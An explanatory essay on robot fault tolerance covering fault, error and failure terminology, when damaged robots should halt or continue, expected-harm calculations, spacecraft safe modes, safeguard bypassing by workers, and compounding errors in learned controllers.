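# Why damaged robots should cut back their activity, and how uncontained errors grow into large failures

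## What do damage, error and failure mean for a robot?

Fault tolerance in robotics is the study of how a robot can keep working, or at least stay safe, after a part or a program goes wrong. This is difficult because a robot acts on a computed picture of its own body and surroundings. Damage can make that picture false, as can a serious error that breaks nothing, and the robot's next movements may then do more harm than the original problem. One position is that such a robot should sharply reduce its activity until a test or a person has determined its condition. Two objections are that stopping can itself be dangerous and that a damaged robot can often adapt and carry on.

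A household robot with one arm is carrying a bottle of hot water past someone seated at a table. A worn coupling inside its shoulder joint slips, and the arm drops by three degrees while the motor stays where it was. The joint's angle sensor sits on the motor side of the coupling, so its reading does not change. The arm is 70 cm long and held straight out, so the hand is now nearly 4 cm lower than the software computes. The planned path carries the bottle 3 cm above the tabletop, so the bottle's base catches the edge of the table and the bottle tips.

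The case is made up, but its parts come from the literature. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot carrying hot water past a person to illustrate a method for planning safer paths. The paper's simulator, FailBench, can loosen a joint or shut one off in mid-motion. In one simulated scene, an arm whose shoulder has shut down hits the table below it. The paper's measurements cover only objects dropped during a tabletop task, so they don't show how often a bad shoulder would scald someone.

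Engineers use separate words for the stages of such an accident. The worn coupling is a *fault*, meaning a defect in a part, a program or a setting. The false hand position in the software is an *error*, a wrong state inside the robot, which a fault or a misjudgement can produce. A *failure* occurs when the robot's outward behaviour departs from what it should do. Here that happens as soon as the hand leaves its planned path, a moment before anything spills. The same failure over open floor would have hurt nobody. *Damage* is a lasting physical fault that changes what the robot can sense or do, such as the worn coupling. A wrong arm length in a settings file would also misplace the hand, but it is a fault without damage.

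If the robot's wheels then skid on the spilled water and the robot falls against the table, the result is a *cascade*, a sequence in which each error or failure causes the next or makes it more likely. *Containment* is any arrangement that keeps an error from spreading to other parts, later actions, other robots or people. A second angle sensor on the far side of the coupling would provide containment if the arm were programmed to halt when the two readings disagree. *Graceful degradation* means losing abilities step by step as faults accumulate, instead of all at once. For example, an arm might lose the ability to reach a high shelf but still be able to set a bottle down.

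### How a robot acts

Most robots repeat a short cycle in which they sense, estimate, decide and move. In a robot arm, for example, sensors report the angle of each joint. No sensor measures the position of the hand, so an estimating program calculates it from the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's segments. A deciding program compares that estimate with the planned path and works out the next small movement. The motors carry it out, and the cycle starts over. The cycle can run very fast. In the early 1990s, *A Fault-Tolerant Intelligent Robotic Control System*, by Marzwell and Tso, described robot arms for work in space whose software could check forces and joint limits 200 times a second.

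Slower cycles usually run on top of the fast one. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre, 2015) describes the common arrangement, in which a planning layer sets out the steps of the mission, an executive layer supervises them, and a behavioural layer reacts to the surroundings from moment to moment. In the household robot, the planning layer handles steps such as "take the water to the table", while the lowest layer handles movements such as "raise the shoulder by half a degree".

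The deciding program relies entirely on the estimate, so an error there can lead to the wrong action. Ferrell, in *Failure Recognition and Fault Tolerance of an Autonomous Robot*, describes how this can happen in Hannibal, a small six-legged walking robot at MIT. Between Hannibal's sensors and its behaviours is a layer of programs, which she calls virtual sensors, that use raw readings to work out the robot's contact with the world, such as whether a foot is on the ground. A broken sensor can make a virtual sensor's result wrong, which then triggers the wrong behaviour. Every program after the broken part may still be running as intended. The same is true of the household arm, whose deciding program steers the hand accurately along a path that is 4 cm too low.

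### From fault to error to failure

The chain of fault, error and failure comes from computing. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, traces the vocabulary to a 1982 conference session on the basic concepts of fault tolerance. The French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie drew up a synthesis in 1985 and led the work on a book of definitions that followed in 1992. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, extended the scheme in 2004. In this scheme, a system delivers a service to a user, which may be a person or another machine. A failure is the event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

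A fault can stay *dormant* for a long time, as the worn coupling does while the robot carries only napkins and spoons. It becomes active, meaning that it produces an error, under the weight of a full bottle. The error then spreads through the robot's ordinary calculations. A wrong shoulder angle gives a wrong hand position, which gives a wrong clearance above the table. The error is *latent* until a check detects it. It becomes a failure only when it affects the service the system delivers to its user, which for a robot arm is mostly the motion of the hand.

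Marzwell and Tso give a shorter robot example, in which a faulty motor leaves a gripper stuck open (the error) and the robot then fails to grasp an object.

A robot's parts also serve one another, so the chain repeats. The coupling's service is to pass the motor's rotation on to the arm. When the coupling slips, it has failed, and that failure is a fault for the shoulder joint. The joint's sensor then reports the motor's angle, which no longer matches the arm's. The estimating program uses this angle to calculate a false hand position and passes it to the deciding program. The estimating program has then failed too, and the false position is an external fault for the deciding program. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, one component's failure is the next component's fault. This also applies beyond the robot, whose failure as a whole is an external fault for any other system that depends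 on it.

The chain of causes behind a failure has no natural starting point. The coupling slipped because it had worn, and it had worn because somebody skipped an inspection or chose a soft alloy. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* uses "fault" for the cause at which the tracing stops. A repair shop will name the coupling as the fault and a designer will name the alloy, and both can be right, since each names the cause it can deal with.

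A fault does not always cause an error, and an error does not always cause a failure. According to the 2004 account, whether an error leads to a failure depends on how the system is built and what it does next. Spare parts or duplicate measurements may compensate for the error. The robot may also never use the wrong value, or may replace it before it matters, as when a camera measures the hand's position again. However, Avižienis and colleagues warn that a system that silently compensates for faults can hide the gradual loss of its spares until none remain. A robot that still performs well after a fault may therefore have less in reserve than its behaviour suggests.

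Other fields use the same words differently enough to mislead. In control engineering, IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* uses "failure" only for a permanent interruption of a required function and calls an intermittent irregularity a malfunction. NASA's draft handbook on fault management (2012) defines error as the difference between the desired state and the estimated state. By that definition, the household arm has no error at the moment of the slip, because the estimated hand position is exactly the desired one. (The draft uses a separate term, "knowledge error", for an inaccurate estimate.) Nguyen and colleagues use "failure" for a loose joint or a drifting sensor, which are faults in the vocabulary of dependable computing.

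### What can go wrong, and how fast

Crestani and colleagues report an analysis of ground robots on military and rescue missions that sorted physical faults into five classes: effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on things), sensors, power, communication and the control system. The analysis also included faults that people introduce through bad design or mistakes in use. FailBench lists faults in actuators, sensors, grippers and power in more detail and marks the onset of each as instant or gradual, but it has no class for software. Marzwell and Tso describe a sudden software fault, and the 2004 taxonomy describes a gradual one, called software aging. Together, these sources give an example of both sudden and gradual onset for each kind of fault.

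| Kind of fault | Sudden onset | Gradual onset |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator (motor or joint) | A joint locks in one position | A joint loosens as its parts wear |
| Sensor | Readings drop out | Readings drift away from the true value |
| Gripper | The fingers jam open or shut | The grip weakens |
| Power | The supply cuts out | The battery delivers less and less |
| Software | The arm reaches a posture its equations cannot handle, and the program issues a wrong command | Memory that the program never releases builds up until it slows or crashes |
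| Communication | Noise on a line scrambles a message | The delay between command and movement grows |

When a joint locks, the robot's motion suddenly stops matching its commands, often with a jolt. Sensor drift is harder to notice because each reading looks much like the one before. The robot's estimate follows the drift, so it may act on false information for days. A fault can also combine both patterns. The shoulder coupling wore gradually and then slipped in an instant, and the arm worked normally for most of the time the coupling was wearing.

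Some problems involve no defective part. Marzwell and Tso use a separate class, operational errors, for unexpected events during a task, such as an obstacle in the path or an object that isn't where the plan assumed it would be. A robot that misjudges its grip on a full bottle has made an operational error. Its hardware works, but its information about the world is as wrong as if a sensor had broken.

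How far a fault's effects spread depends less on the kind of fault than on what relies on the broken part. Ferrell contrasts two faults on a single leg of the robot Hannibal. A broken ankle sensor makes it harder for the leg to detect the ground, but the leg's other sensors can fill in. A dead shoulder actuator leaves the leg unable to carry weight, which threatens the whole robot's balance. Ferrell argues for confining an error to the lowest level at which it occurs, because it corrupts more of the system's state as it spreads to higher levels and takes more forms the longer it lasts. The ankle fault can be confined this way, but the shoulder fault forces Hannibal to change its gait and walk on five legs, which is a clear example of graceful degradation. Ferrell tested such responses by physically disabling sensors and actuators and then enabling them again.

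NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) defines a fault containment region as a set of components that share hardware resources, so that a single fault can affect them all. A shoulder motor and an elbow motor on one power supply would be in the same region. Data links generally do not count as shared resources, so two computers with separate power can be in separate regions even if one sends the other false numbers. Separating the hardware stops a short circuit from spreading, but stopping false numbers also requires some check on the data.

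### Stop, continue with limits, or continue as before

A robot can follow a policy of halting whenever it detects a fault, which engineers call *fail-stop* and some authors call fail-freeze. The household arm would brake its joints and hold the bottle where it is. Marzwell and Tso report that the Telerobot system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory stopped its arm when monitoring found something wrong, which gave the human operators a starting point for recovery. Crestani and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a robot unable to recover on its own was usually switched off in a safe state, ending the mission. A *safe state* is a condition the robot can hold without adding to the danger, and it depends on the robot's body, load and location. For example, an arm at rest over an empty floor is in a safe state, but it probably would not be if it were holding an open pan of boiling water over somebody's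 lap.

A robot can also continue in a *degraded mode*, a defined way of operating with fewer permitted actions or tighter limits than normal. The household arm might move at a quarter of its usual speed, keep its hand well above every surface and do nothing except put the bottle down on the nearest clear counter.

The robot can also continue as before. Sometimes this is deliberate, because the software has compensated for the fault and the robot can still finish the delivery at full speed. *Fail-active* describes any policy of continuing all or part of the task with the fault present, so it also covers a robot working in a degraded mode. But a robot also continues as before when nothing has detected the fault, as the arm in the example did between the slip and the edge of the table.

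## Why should a damaged robot do less?

The argument for cutting back applies from when a fault is detected until somebody knows what the fault has done. Damage makes the robot's model of itself wrong, so the robot may misjudge the effect of its next movement. The first symptom rarely shows the full extent of the damage, and faults with a common cause occur together, so more may be wrong than has been detected. Some actions are irreversible. Waiting usually does little harm and provides more information. If all these premises are true of a fault, the robot should do much less in the meantime, but each is true only of some faults.

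### How far the premises hold

A robot's software chooses each movement based on assumptions about the robot's body. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on making robots safe and dependable, lists sensor drift and worn actuators among the problems that can make those assumptions wrong. It also notes that the same command can have different physical results depending on the robot's state, so the command alone isn't enough to tell whether a movement is safe. The household arm's slipped coupling, for example, turned a movement that would have missed the table into a collision.

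This premise fails when the software models the damage correctly. If an elbow locks at a known angle and the software uses that angle, the arm loses some reach, but the software can still estimate the hand's position as well as before. Some robots can also relearn their own bodies while they work. The premise is strongest when nobody has explained the fault.

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) flew on Mars, is an example of how little a first symptom can reveal. On 18 January 2024 it climbed to 12 metres, hovered and came down, and its radio link failed. Controllers regained contact and, as Scientific American reported, hoped to fly it again. One image showed the shadow of a rotor tip that had lost perhaps a quarter of its length. But all four blades had snapped about a third of the way from the tip, and the rest of one blade had come off at the root.

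JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the most likely sequence. The navigation camera found too few features to track on smooth sand, so the helicopter touched down with too much sideways speed, then pitched and rolled. The sudden tilt overloaded the blades and broke them. The damaged rotor then shook hard enough to tear off what was left of one blade, and it drew so much power that the radio cut out, which was the first symptom controllers noticed.

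A damaged robot should do less because a first symptom often looks the same whether the damage behind it is small or large. Engineers can sometimes identify the cause. When NASA's Mars Odyssey spacecraft put itself on standby in November 2009, they traced the event to a memory error with a known source, according to JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Safe Standby* (2009). Odyssey was relaying signals again within a week.

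Ingenuity's blades also illustrate common causes. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, told SpaceNews that similar loads had probably broken all four at the same weak point. When faults can share a cause, a robot with one known fault is more likely to have another. For example, suppose each of two joints breaks by itself in 1 shift out of 1,000, and a hard fall, which breaks both, happens in 1 shift out of 2,000. If the left joint is broken, the chance that the right one is broken too is about 1 in 3, compared with 1 in 1,000 if falls never happened.

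Backup parts protect against this less than one would expect from their number. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicates may share software, calibration or a power supply. Two angle sensors calibrated from the same wrong file will give matching readings that are both wrong. However, if a bearing has failed just from age, its failure is only weak evidence about the condition of the rest of the robot.

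Whether an action is irreversible depends on the task. A laundry robot that drops a sock can pick it up again, but a robot that scalds someone can't undo the burn. Designers have to judge in advance which mistakes will do little harm, and they can be wrong. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, recounts the 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. An electrical fault during a test grew into an arc that released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. Robot designers draw up worst cases in much the same way.

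A robot that cuts back its activity after a fault can later return to full work, as NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter did in 2009. Its computer reset itself four times that year without warning. Each time, the spacecraft went into *safe mode*, a degraded mode in which it switches off non-essential equipment and keeps its power, temperature and contact with Earth steady. It returned to full work within a few days of each of the first three resets, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter Resumes Observations*. After the fourth, on 26 August, engineers kept it in safe mode until 8 December.

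JPL's *Preventive Care Continues; Science on Hold* (2009) explains that by early September the engineers' analysis had found a hidden danger. Two more resets, each worse than any so far and only minutes apart, could have jeopardised the spacecraft if they fell in a certain pattern. The engineers thought this unlikely, but they used the wait to rewrite files in the orbiter's permanent memory and remove the risk. They still did not know why the computer kept resetting. Waiting alone would not have been enough to remove the danger, since three shorter stops earlier in the year had left the same weakness undiscovered.

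Waiting was also fairly safe for the orbiter, which could keep circling Mars with nobody nearby. A robot that stops on a production line holds up everything behind it, and one that is balancing or carrying a load may cause harm by stopping.

### The arithmetic of an unexplained fault

The size of the cut depends on how bad the damage might be. The figures in this example are invented. A healthy household robot causes harm in 1 action out of 10,000. Then it develops a fault nobody can explain. The damage is equally likely to be minor, so that the robot causes harm in 1 action out of 5,000, or severe, so that it causes harm in 1 out of 50.

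The expected rate of harm is the average of the two:

½ × 1/5,000 + ½ × 1/50 = 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101

That is about 1 action in 99, or roughly a hundred times the healthy rate. If the robot performs 100 actions an hour, it used to cause harm about once in 100 hours and can now be expected to do so about once an hour. Halving its activity reduces this to about once in two hours, still some fifty times the healthy hourly risk. To return to the old hourly risk by slowing down alone, the robot would have to perform only one action an hour.

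Halving a robot's activity offsets damage that doubles its risk. Here the damage has either doubled the risk or multiplied it by 200, and the severe case accounts for 99 per cent of the expected harm. Cutting activity only in proportion to the visible fault would leave much of that harm in place.

The result depends heavily on how likely severe damage is. If only 1 unexplained fault in 100 were severe, the expected rate would be about 1 in 2,500, four times the healthy rate, and the robot could offset the increase by working at a quarter of its normal pace. A sharp cut is therefore justified only if severe damage is both reasonably likely and much worse than minor damage.

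A short test can change the risk far more than slowing down can. If it rules out severe damage, the rate falls to 1 in 5,000. The robot can then work at half pace with the same hourly risk as when it was healthy, or at full pace with twice that risk. An imperfect test helps less. Suppose the test passes every robot with minor damage but passes 1 in 10 of those with severe damage. Among the robots that pass, 1 in 11 is severely damaged.

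| What is known about the robot | Chance of harm per action | Compared with a healthy robot |
|---|---|---|
| It is healthy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| It has an unexplained fault | 1 in 99 | 101 times |
| It has since done 50 actions without harm | 1 in 181 | 55 times |
| It has passed a test that misses 1 severe case in 10 | 1 in 500 | 20 times |
| It has passed a test that rules out severe damage | 1 in 5,000 | 2 times |

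The 50 harmless actions in the table represent a robot carrying on to see what happens. This does provide information, because a severely damaged robot would probably have caused harm by then. But the robot has about a 1 in 3 chance of causing harm during those actions, and even if it causes none, the risk is still 55 times the level for a healthy robot.

A test also has to be safer than the work it replaces. Ingenuity's last flight was a cautious test, a brief vertical hop to check its systems after the previous flight had ended early. To land, the helicopter still needed a good estimate of its own speed, but the ground gave its camera little to track. Grip has said that unobserved damage from the previous flight could also have contributed to the breakage. For the household arm, a safer test would be to put the bottle down first, if it can do so safely, and then move the empty hand slowly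 in open space while a camera checks its position.

### When carrying on is right

The same figures give a rule for when the robot should act without waiting. Let b be the benefit of doing a task now, H the cost of the harm it might cause, and p the present chance of that harm. Acting now is worth b − pH on average. The alternative is to hold off, run the test, and do the task only if the result is good enough. Call the average worth of that plan W, the value of waiting for information. W is never less than zero if stopping is itself harmless, because the robot can always drop the task. Acting now is right when b − pH is greater than W, which is the same as saying:

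b > pH + W

The robot should act now only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm plus the value of waiting, W. Suppose q is the chance of a good result, b′ is the benefit left after the delay, p′ is the chance of harm after a good result, and H is the size of that harm. Then W = q(b′ − p′H), or zero if that is negative.

Suppose delivering hot water has a benefit of 1 unit and could cause a harm of 1,000 units. For the healthy robot, the expected harm is 0.1, so the delivery is worth making. After the unexplained fault, the expected harm is 10.1, so the robot should hold off. If a test then rules out severe damage, the expected harm falls to 0.2, and the delivery is once again worth making, even if the water has cooled and the benefit is down to 0.9.

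A more urgent errand, such as delivering medicine, might be worth 15. If it would still be worth 14 after the test, then W is ½ × (14 − 0.2), or 6.9. Acting now would be justified only if the benefit were more than 10.1 + 6.9 = 17, so the robot should run the test first. If the medicine would be useless by the time the test finished, W would be zero. The benefit of 15 would then exceed the required 10.1, so the robot should go at once. The two cases differ only in how much benefit the delay would remove. If stopping would itself cause harm, avoiding that harm adds to the benefit of carrying on.

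### Lost work and needless halts

The most obvious objection to cutting back is that idle robots produce nothing. Spaceflight has good records of how much time precautionary shutdowns take up. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) models the timing of safe-mode shutdowns using records of 240 of them on 21 spacecraft. In the fitted model, shutdowns are 245 days apart on average and recovery takes an average of 56 hours, or about 1 per cent of a mission. The full loss is larger, because engineers may take days to notice a shutdown. The model also leaves out shutdowns that set off further ones.

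An average can also obscure serious harm to a particular mission. Pujari and colleagues simulated a proposed Mars orbiter whose electric engines might have to run for weeks or months at a time. In a near-worst case it lost 82 to 85 days out of six years, and they warn that missed thrust can delay a spacecraft by more than the time it spent shut down. Scientific American's *Mars Moil* described the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter as "little more than deadweight" during its long wait in 2009, when it made no observations for more than three months.

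Factories have some figures on unnecessary stops, though the stops come from people walking near a robot and not from faults. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied two working cells where a laser scanner halts the robot if anyone enters a zone around it. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep setting off the scanner. A small zone causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move slowly enough to halt in time. They scored each candidate zone by the time it would lose:

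(cost of one stop × number of stops) + (cost of slow running × share of full speed given up)

They filmed where people walked over several shifts, replayed the recorded paths against each candidate zone and picked the zone with the lowest total. In one cell this cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9 per cent on average. Two cells are a small sample, but the result suggests that badly placed stops can noticeably reduce output, and that a firm can recover some of the loss while keeping the required separation. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replays laser scans from the production of ten motors and similarly concludes that a monitor using three-dimensional information could avoid some of the halts that a fixed 20 cm margin triggers. A fault alarm has a similar trade-off because a more sensitive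 setting catches more damage but also stops more healthy robots.

Sakharov's broader reply to the complaint about lost work is that validated protection can widen the range of conditions in which a machine can run. The collider's operators can raise the energy stored in its beam only because protective systems limit what a stray beam could destroy. Similarly, a robot that halts reliably might be trusted with hot water, while one that doesn't would be limited to napkins. Sakharov bases this argument on how such machines work and doesn't measure the running time gained.

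A related objection is that many faults turn out to be harmless. The orbiter's first reset of 2009 may have been one of these. JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode* describes safe mode as the spacecraft's programmed response to a condition when it has no more specific response. One possible trigger was a cosmic ray that produced a false voltage reading for 9 millionths of a second. *Mars Orbiter Resumes Normal Science Operations* (2009) reports that engineers simulated the false reading on the ground and confirmed that the spacecraft would respond as expected. They had the orbiter working again within days.

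But after a similar reset in June, they reopened the question of what had caused both, according to JPL's *Mars Orbiter Resumes Science Observations* (2009). The gaps between the four resets had shrunk from roughly 100 days to nine weeks to 20 days, which prompted the longer analysis. A run of supposedly harmless faults was a reason for concern, even if any one of the early stops might look needless in hindsight. The experience also made a later stop easier to keep short. After a similar reset in September of the following year, the orbiter was observing again after three days, according to JPL's *Orbiter Resumes Science Observations*.

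The rule for acting now can also show how many needless halts are worth accepting. In the earlier example, a delivery worth 1 unit drops to 0.9 after a test that always detects severe damage. Halting for the test is worthwhile as long as more than about 1 fault in 190 is severe, so the robot could halt needlessly nearly 190 times for each halt that mattered and still gain overall. If the delay halved the delivery's value, the break-even point would be about 1 in 39. A quick test therefore makes frequent halts much easier to justify. Where a fault can do little harm and delay loses a lot, as in sorting laundry for a waiting truck, carrying on can be the better choice by the same calculation.

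### Halts that people override

A halt protects people only if operators leave it in place. Suppose they override it after 1 fault in 4 and run the robot at full pace. On the invented figures above, the average risk after a fault would still be about 25 times a healthy robot's, even if the robot did nothing in the other three cases.

Good evidence shows that people bypass safety devices on ordinary machinery. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that an average of 27.2 per cent of machines had a bypassed safeguard, including 10 per cent with a permanent bypass. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypass at a company they worked for or supervised. *GERMANY* (2022), a summary of the findings by the French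 workplace-risk body EUROGIP, reports about 10,000 injuries a year from tampering with protective devices.

These estimates come from people DGUV recruited through trade fairs, journals and social media, and they cover machines in general. They don't measure how often people override a robot that has halted after a fault. But the survey also asked when people bypass safeguards most often, and 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance, more than any other task. A robot's condition is unknown during that work. DGUV (2021) reports that most people who work on a bypassed machine know about the bypass, but few feel at greater risk.

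The survey also gives some reason to think that the problem is avoidable. Technicians often have to watch a machine move to find a fault, and DGUV notes that staff have an incentive to defeat the safeguard if the manufacturer provides no safe way to do this. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise traces much of the bypassing to machines that lack safe arrangements for setup and troubleshooting. People also seem to bypass devices less often when they hinder the work less. About 45 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, but only 15 per cent said so of less obstructive devices such as light barriers. This favours giving a damaged robot a slow, restricted mode in which a technician can move one joint at a time, because staff have an incentive to override the stop if the only alternative is full power.

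Management also seems to matter. Respondents estimated that bypassing affected 33 per cent of machines where superiors tolerated it, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. This is a correlation, and firms with more awkward machines may have more tolerant managers.

Firms may also put up with a badly tuned halt because changing it is a burden. Bajrami and colleagues could recruit only two companies for their trial, and found that even these were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, since any change meant a new risk assessment. A manufacturer that wants operators to leave a fault halt switched on would therefore do well to find out, before the robot is approved, how often the halt goes off needlessly.

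## How does one error lead to the next?

A robot that performs 100 actions will usually make more errors than one that performs 10, even if no error affects any other. Independent errors don't change the risk of further errors, but in a cascade an error raises that risk, which is why a robot might cut back after an error instead of working less all the time.

One error can produce another in several ways. The robot may correct its position using a false reading, or shift load from a broken part onto sound ones. A recovery routine may treat the wrong problem. The robot may also use up a resource that several of its functions share, or a learned controller may encounter situations that its training didn't cover.

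### Correcting a false reading

A robot arm's sense-and-move cycle is a form of feedback control. If a measurement is wrong, the controller moves the arm off target and holds it there.

Suppose a two-wheeled robot balances upright using only a tilt sensor, and the sensor has slipped in its mount by 2 degrees. The controller tilts the body until the reading is zero, so the robot is now leaning 2 degrees forward. It can hold that lean only by speeding up, at a rate equal to gravity times the tangent of the angle:

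9.8 m/s² × tan 2° ≈ 0.34 m/s²

After three seconds the robot is moving at about 1 metre a second. It keeps accelerating until its wheels reach their top speed, and then it falls over. A second measurement, such as wheel speed, could have exposed the problem. The Japanese space telescope Hitomi broke up in 2016 after its control system tried to cancel a rotation that wasn't happening.

Some controllers also adjust their own model of the machine as they run. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a problem with these adaptive controllers called bursting. While the machine runs steadily, its measurements contain too little information to keep the model accurate, so the model drifts until the machine starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the missing information, the model recovers, and the machine settles again. This complicates the argument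 that a damaged robot should do less, because a robot that barely moves gives an adaptive controller little information. Such a robot may also need to suspend adjustments to its model.

### Shifting load to sound parts

Suppose four motors share the load on a robot's lifting platform equally. If one fails, each of the other three carries a third of the load instead of a quarter, or 33 per cent more. The heat in a motor's windings rises roughly with the square of the force it produces, so each remaining motor produces about 78 per cent more heat and is more likely to burn out. If another does, the last two carry half the load each and produce four times the original heat, which makes a further failure more likely still.

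*Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) analyses this process mathematically, using an example that roughly imitates a power grid. It notes that failures also spread this way when uneven materials fracture.

If the robot's software knows which motor has failed, it can reduce the load to three quarters, which returns each remaining motor to its original share. A cut in proportion to the visible fault is enough here, as long as the other motors are sound.

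### Recovering from the wrong problem

Suppose the pressure sensor in a robot's gripper goes dead while the robot is holding a glass, and the software receives a reading of zero. The software follows its rules correctly, but they don't account for a dead sensor. One rule treats low pressure as a sign that the object is slipping, so the gripper tightens. Because the reading stays at zero, the gripper keeps tightening until the glass breaks. Another rule treats continued zero pressure as a sign that the object has been dropped, so the arm reaches down to search the floor while the gripper is still full of broken glass.

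Recovery routines are riskier than ordinary work because they run when the robot's information is least reliable, and they often use more force or less familiar movements. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, after its software had misclassified the collision. A recovery routine can limit this danger by checking whether its action had the expected effect. If a robot tightens its grip on a glass and the pressure reading doesn't change at all, the problem is more likely to be in the sensor than in the glass.

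### Running out of power, time or attention

Errors can also spread between parts that have no direct connection but share a limited supply. A jammed wheel can draw so much current that the battery voltage dips and the robot's computer restarts. Ingenuity lost its radio in a similar way when its broken rotor drew too much power.

A fault can also use up processing time that other tasks need. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre a second checks for obstacles every 0.05 seconds, so it travels 5 cm between checks. A faulty sensor then floods the processor with error messages, and the checks slow to one every 0.5 seconds. The robot now travels 50 cm between checks, even though its obstacle detector still works.

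Human attention is another shared supply. If an operator needs 2 minutes to assess an alarm, a robot that raises 20 alarms an hour takes up 40 minutes of each hour. At 40 alarms an hour, the operator would need 80 minutes, so a queue builds up and an urgent alarm may wait behind trivial ones. The operator may also be poorly prepared to help. Williams and Yampolskiy note that as automation increases, its supervisors pay less attention and understand its behaviour less well.

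### Learned controllers in unfamiliar situations

Many newer robots use learned controllers. In *imitation learning*, for example, a neural network trains on recordings of someone doing a task and learns to predict what that person would do next. The recordings mostly show the task going well, so a small error can take the robot into a situation that none of them show. The network is more likely to choose badly there, and a bad choice takes the robot even further from the situations in the recordings.

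Suppose a robot takes T = 100 steps to carry a tray. In situations like those in the recordings, it chooses a wrong action with probability ε = 0.001 at each step. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it makes an average of εT = 0.1 wrong actions per run.

Now suppose that after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 spoils all 100 steps, and one at step 51 spoils 50. On average, a first mistake spoils about 50 steps, and the chance of making one during the trip is about 0.1, so the expected number of wrong actions is about 5. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of wrong actions can grow with the square of the task's length. Their bound is on the order of εT², which is 10 in this example. Doubling the length of the trip doubles εT but quadruples εT².

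If the robot always gets back on course within 5 steps, the expected number of wrong actions drops from 5 to about 0.5. Halting within 5 steps would limit wrong actions just as well, but the tray would not be delivered. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the network over several rounds while gradually transferring control from the demonstrator to the network, so that it also practised in situations its mistakes had created. This improved its play in two video games.

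In the 2010 result, each action is either right or wrong. A robot's joint angles and forces vary continuously, so a learned controller is nearly always slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in some such tasks the robot's error can exceed the error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the machine is stable, meaning that the effect of a push dies away by itself, and the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. To take invented numbers, a position error of 0.1 mm that grows by 5 per cent a step reaches 13 mm after 100 steps and 1.7 metres after 200.

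Their proof uses two machines that respond differently to the same commands. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the machines apart, and imitating the demonstrator well on one can destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep either machine stable but leave the task undone. Damage may create a similar ambiguity, because demonstrations on an undamaged robot don't show how it will respond once damaged.

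Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a stable system designed to be hard to imitate. The error of a simple learned controller built up quickly. Sending no commands at all led to larger errors at first, but these didn't accumulate, and in the end it did better than every learned controller they tried. This supports halting only for machines that settle by themselves, unlike the balancing robot, which would fall over.

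The exponential result applies to controllers that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a simple kind of random noise. In the simulation, *diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than simple imitation. *Action chunking*, in which the robot carries out several planned actions before using new observations, improved the results further. Simple imitation can also work well if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the machine is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can guarantee that errors won't grow exponentially.

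Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) question how much compounding errors matter in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They trained a simulated robot arm to screw a leg into a tabletop, using demonstrations from a consistent scripted program. With only 100 demonstrations, the arm did best when it carried out 4 actions between observations, which suggests that compounding errors were a serious problem. With 200 or more, it did best when it used new observations after nearly every action. The bigger problem was demonstrators whose actions depended on things the controller couldn't see or remember, such as how long they had paused. The comparison covers only one task. A newly damaged robot may be closer to the case with little data, since its training probably included few or no examples of its damaged body.

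### Tests with damaged robots

*Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on damage. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On a set of simulated tasks, one such model succeeded 97 per cent of the time with an undamaged arm and 48 per cent on average with one joint locked. Success ranged from 0 to 87 per cent depending on which joint was locked.

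Some of those failures were unavoidable, because the arm could no longer reach what it needed. To separate these failures from compounding error, Jo and colleagues locked a joint for a set number of steps, then released it and let the model continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the model finished the task. The arm worked normally again, but it was now in a situation that the model handled badly. An early halt might therefore help even with a temporary fault, because it leaves the robot closer to situations it can handle.

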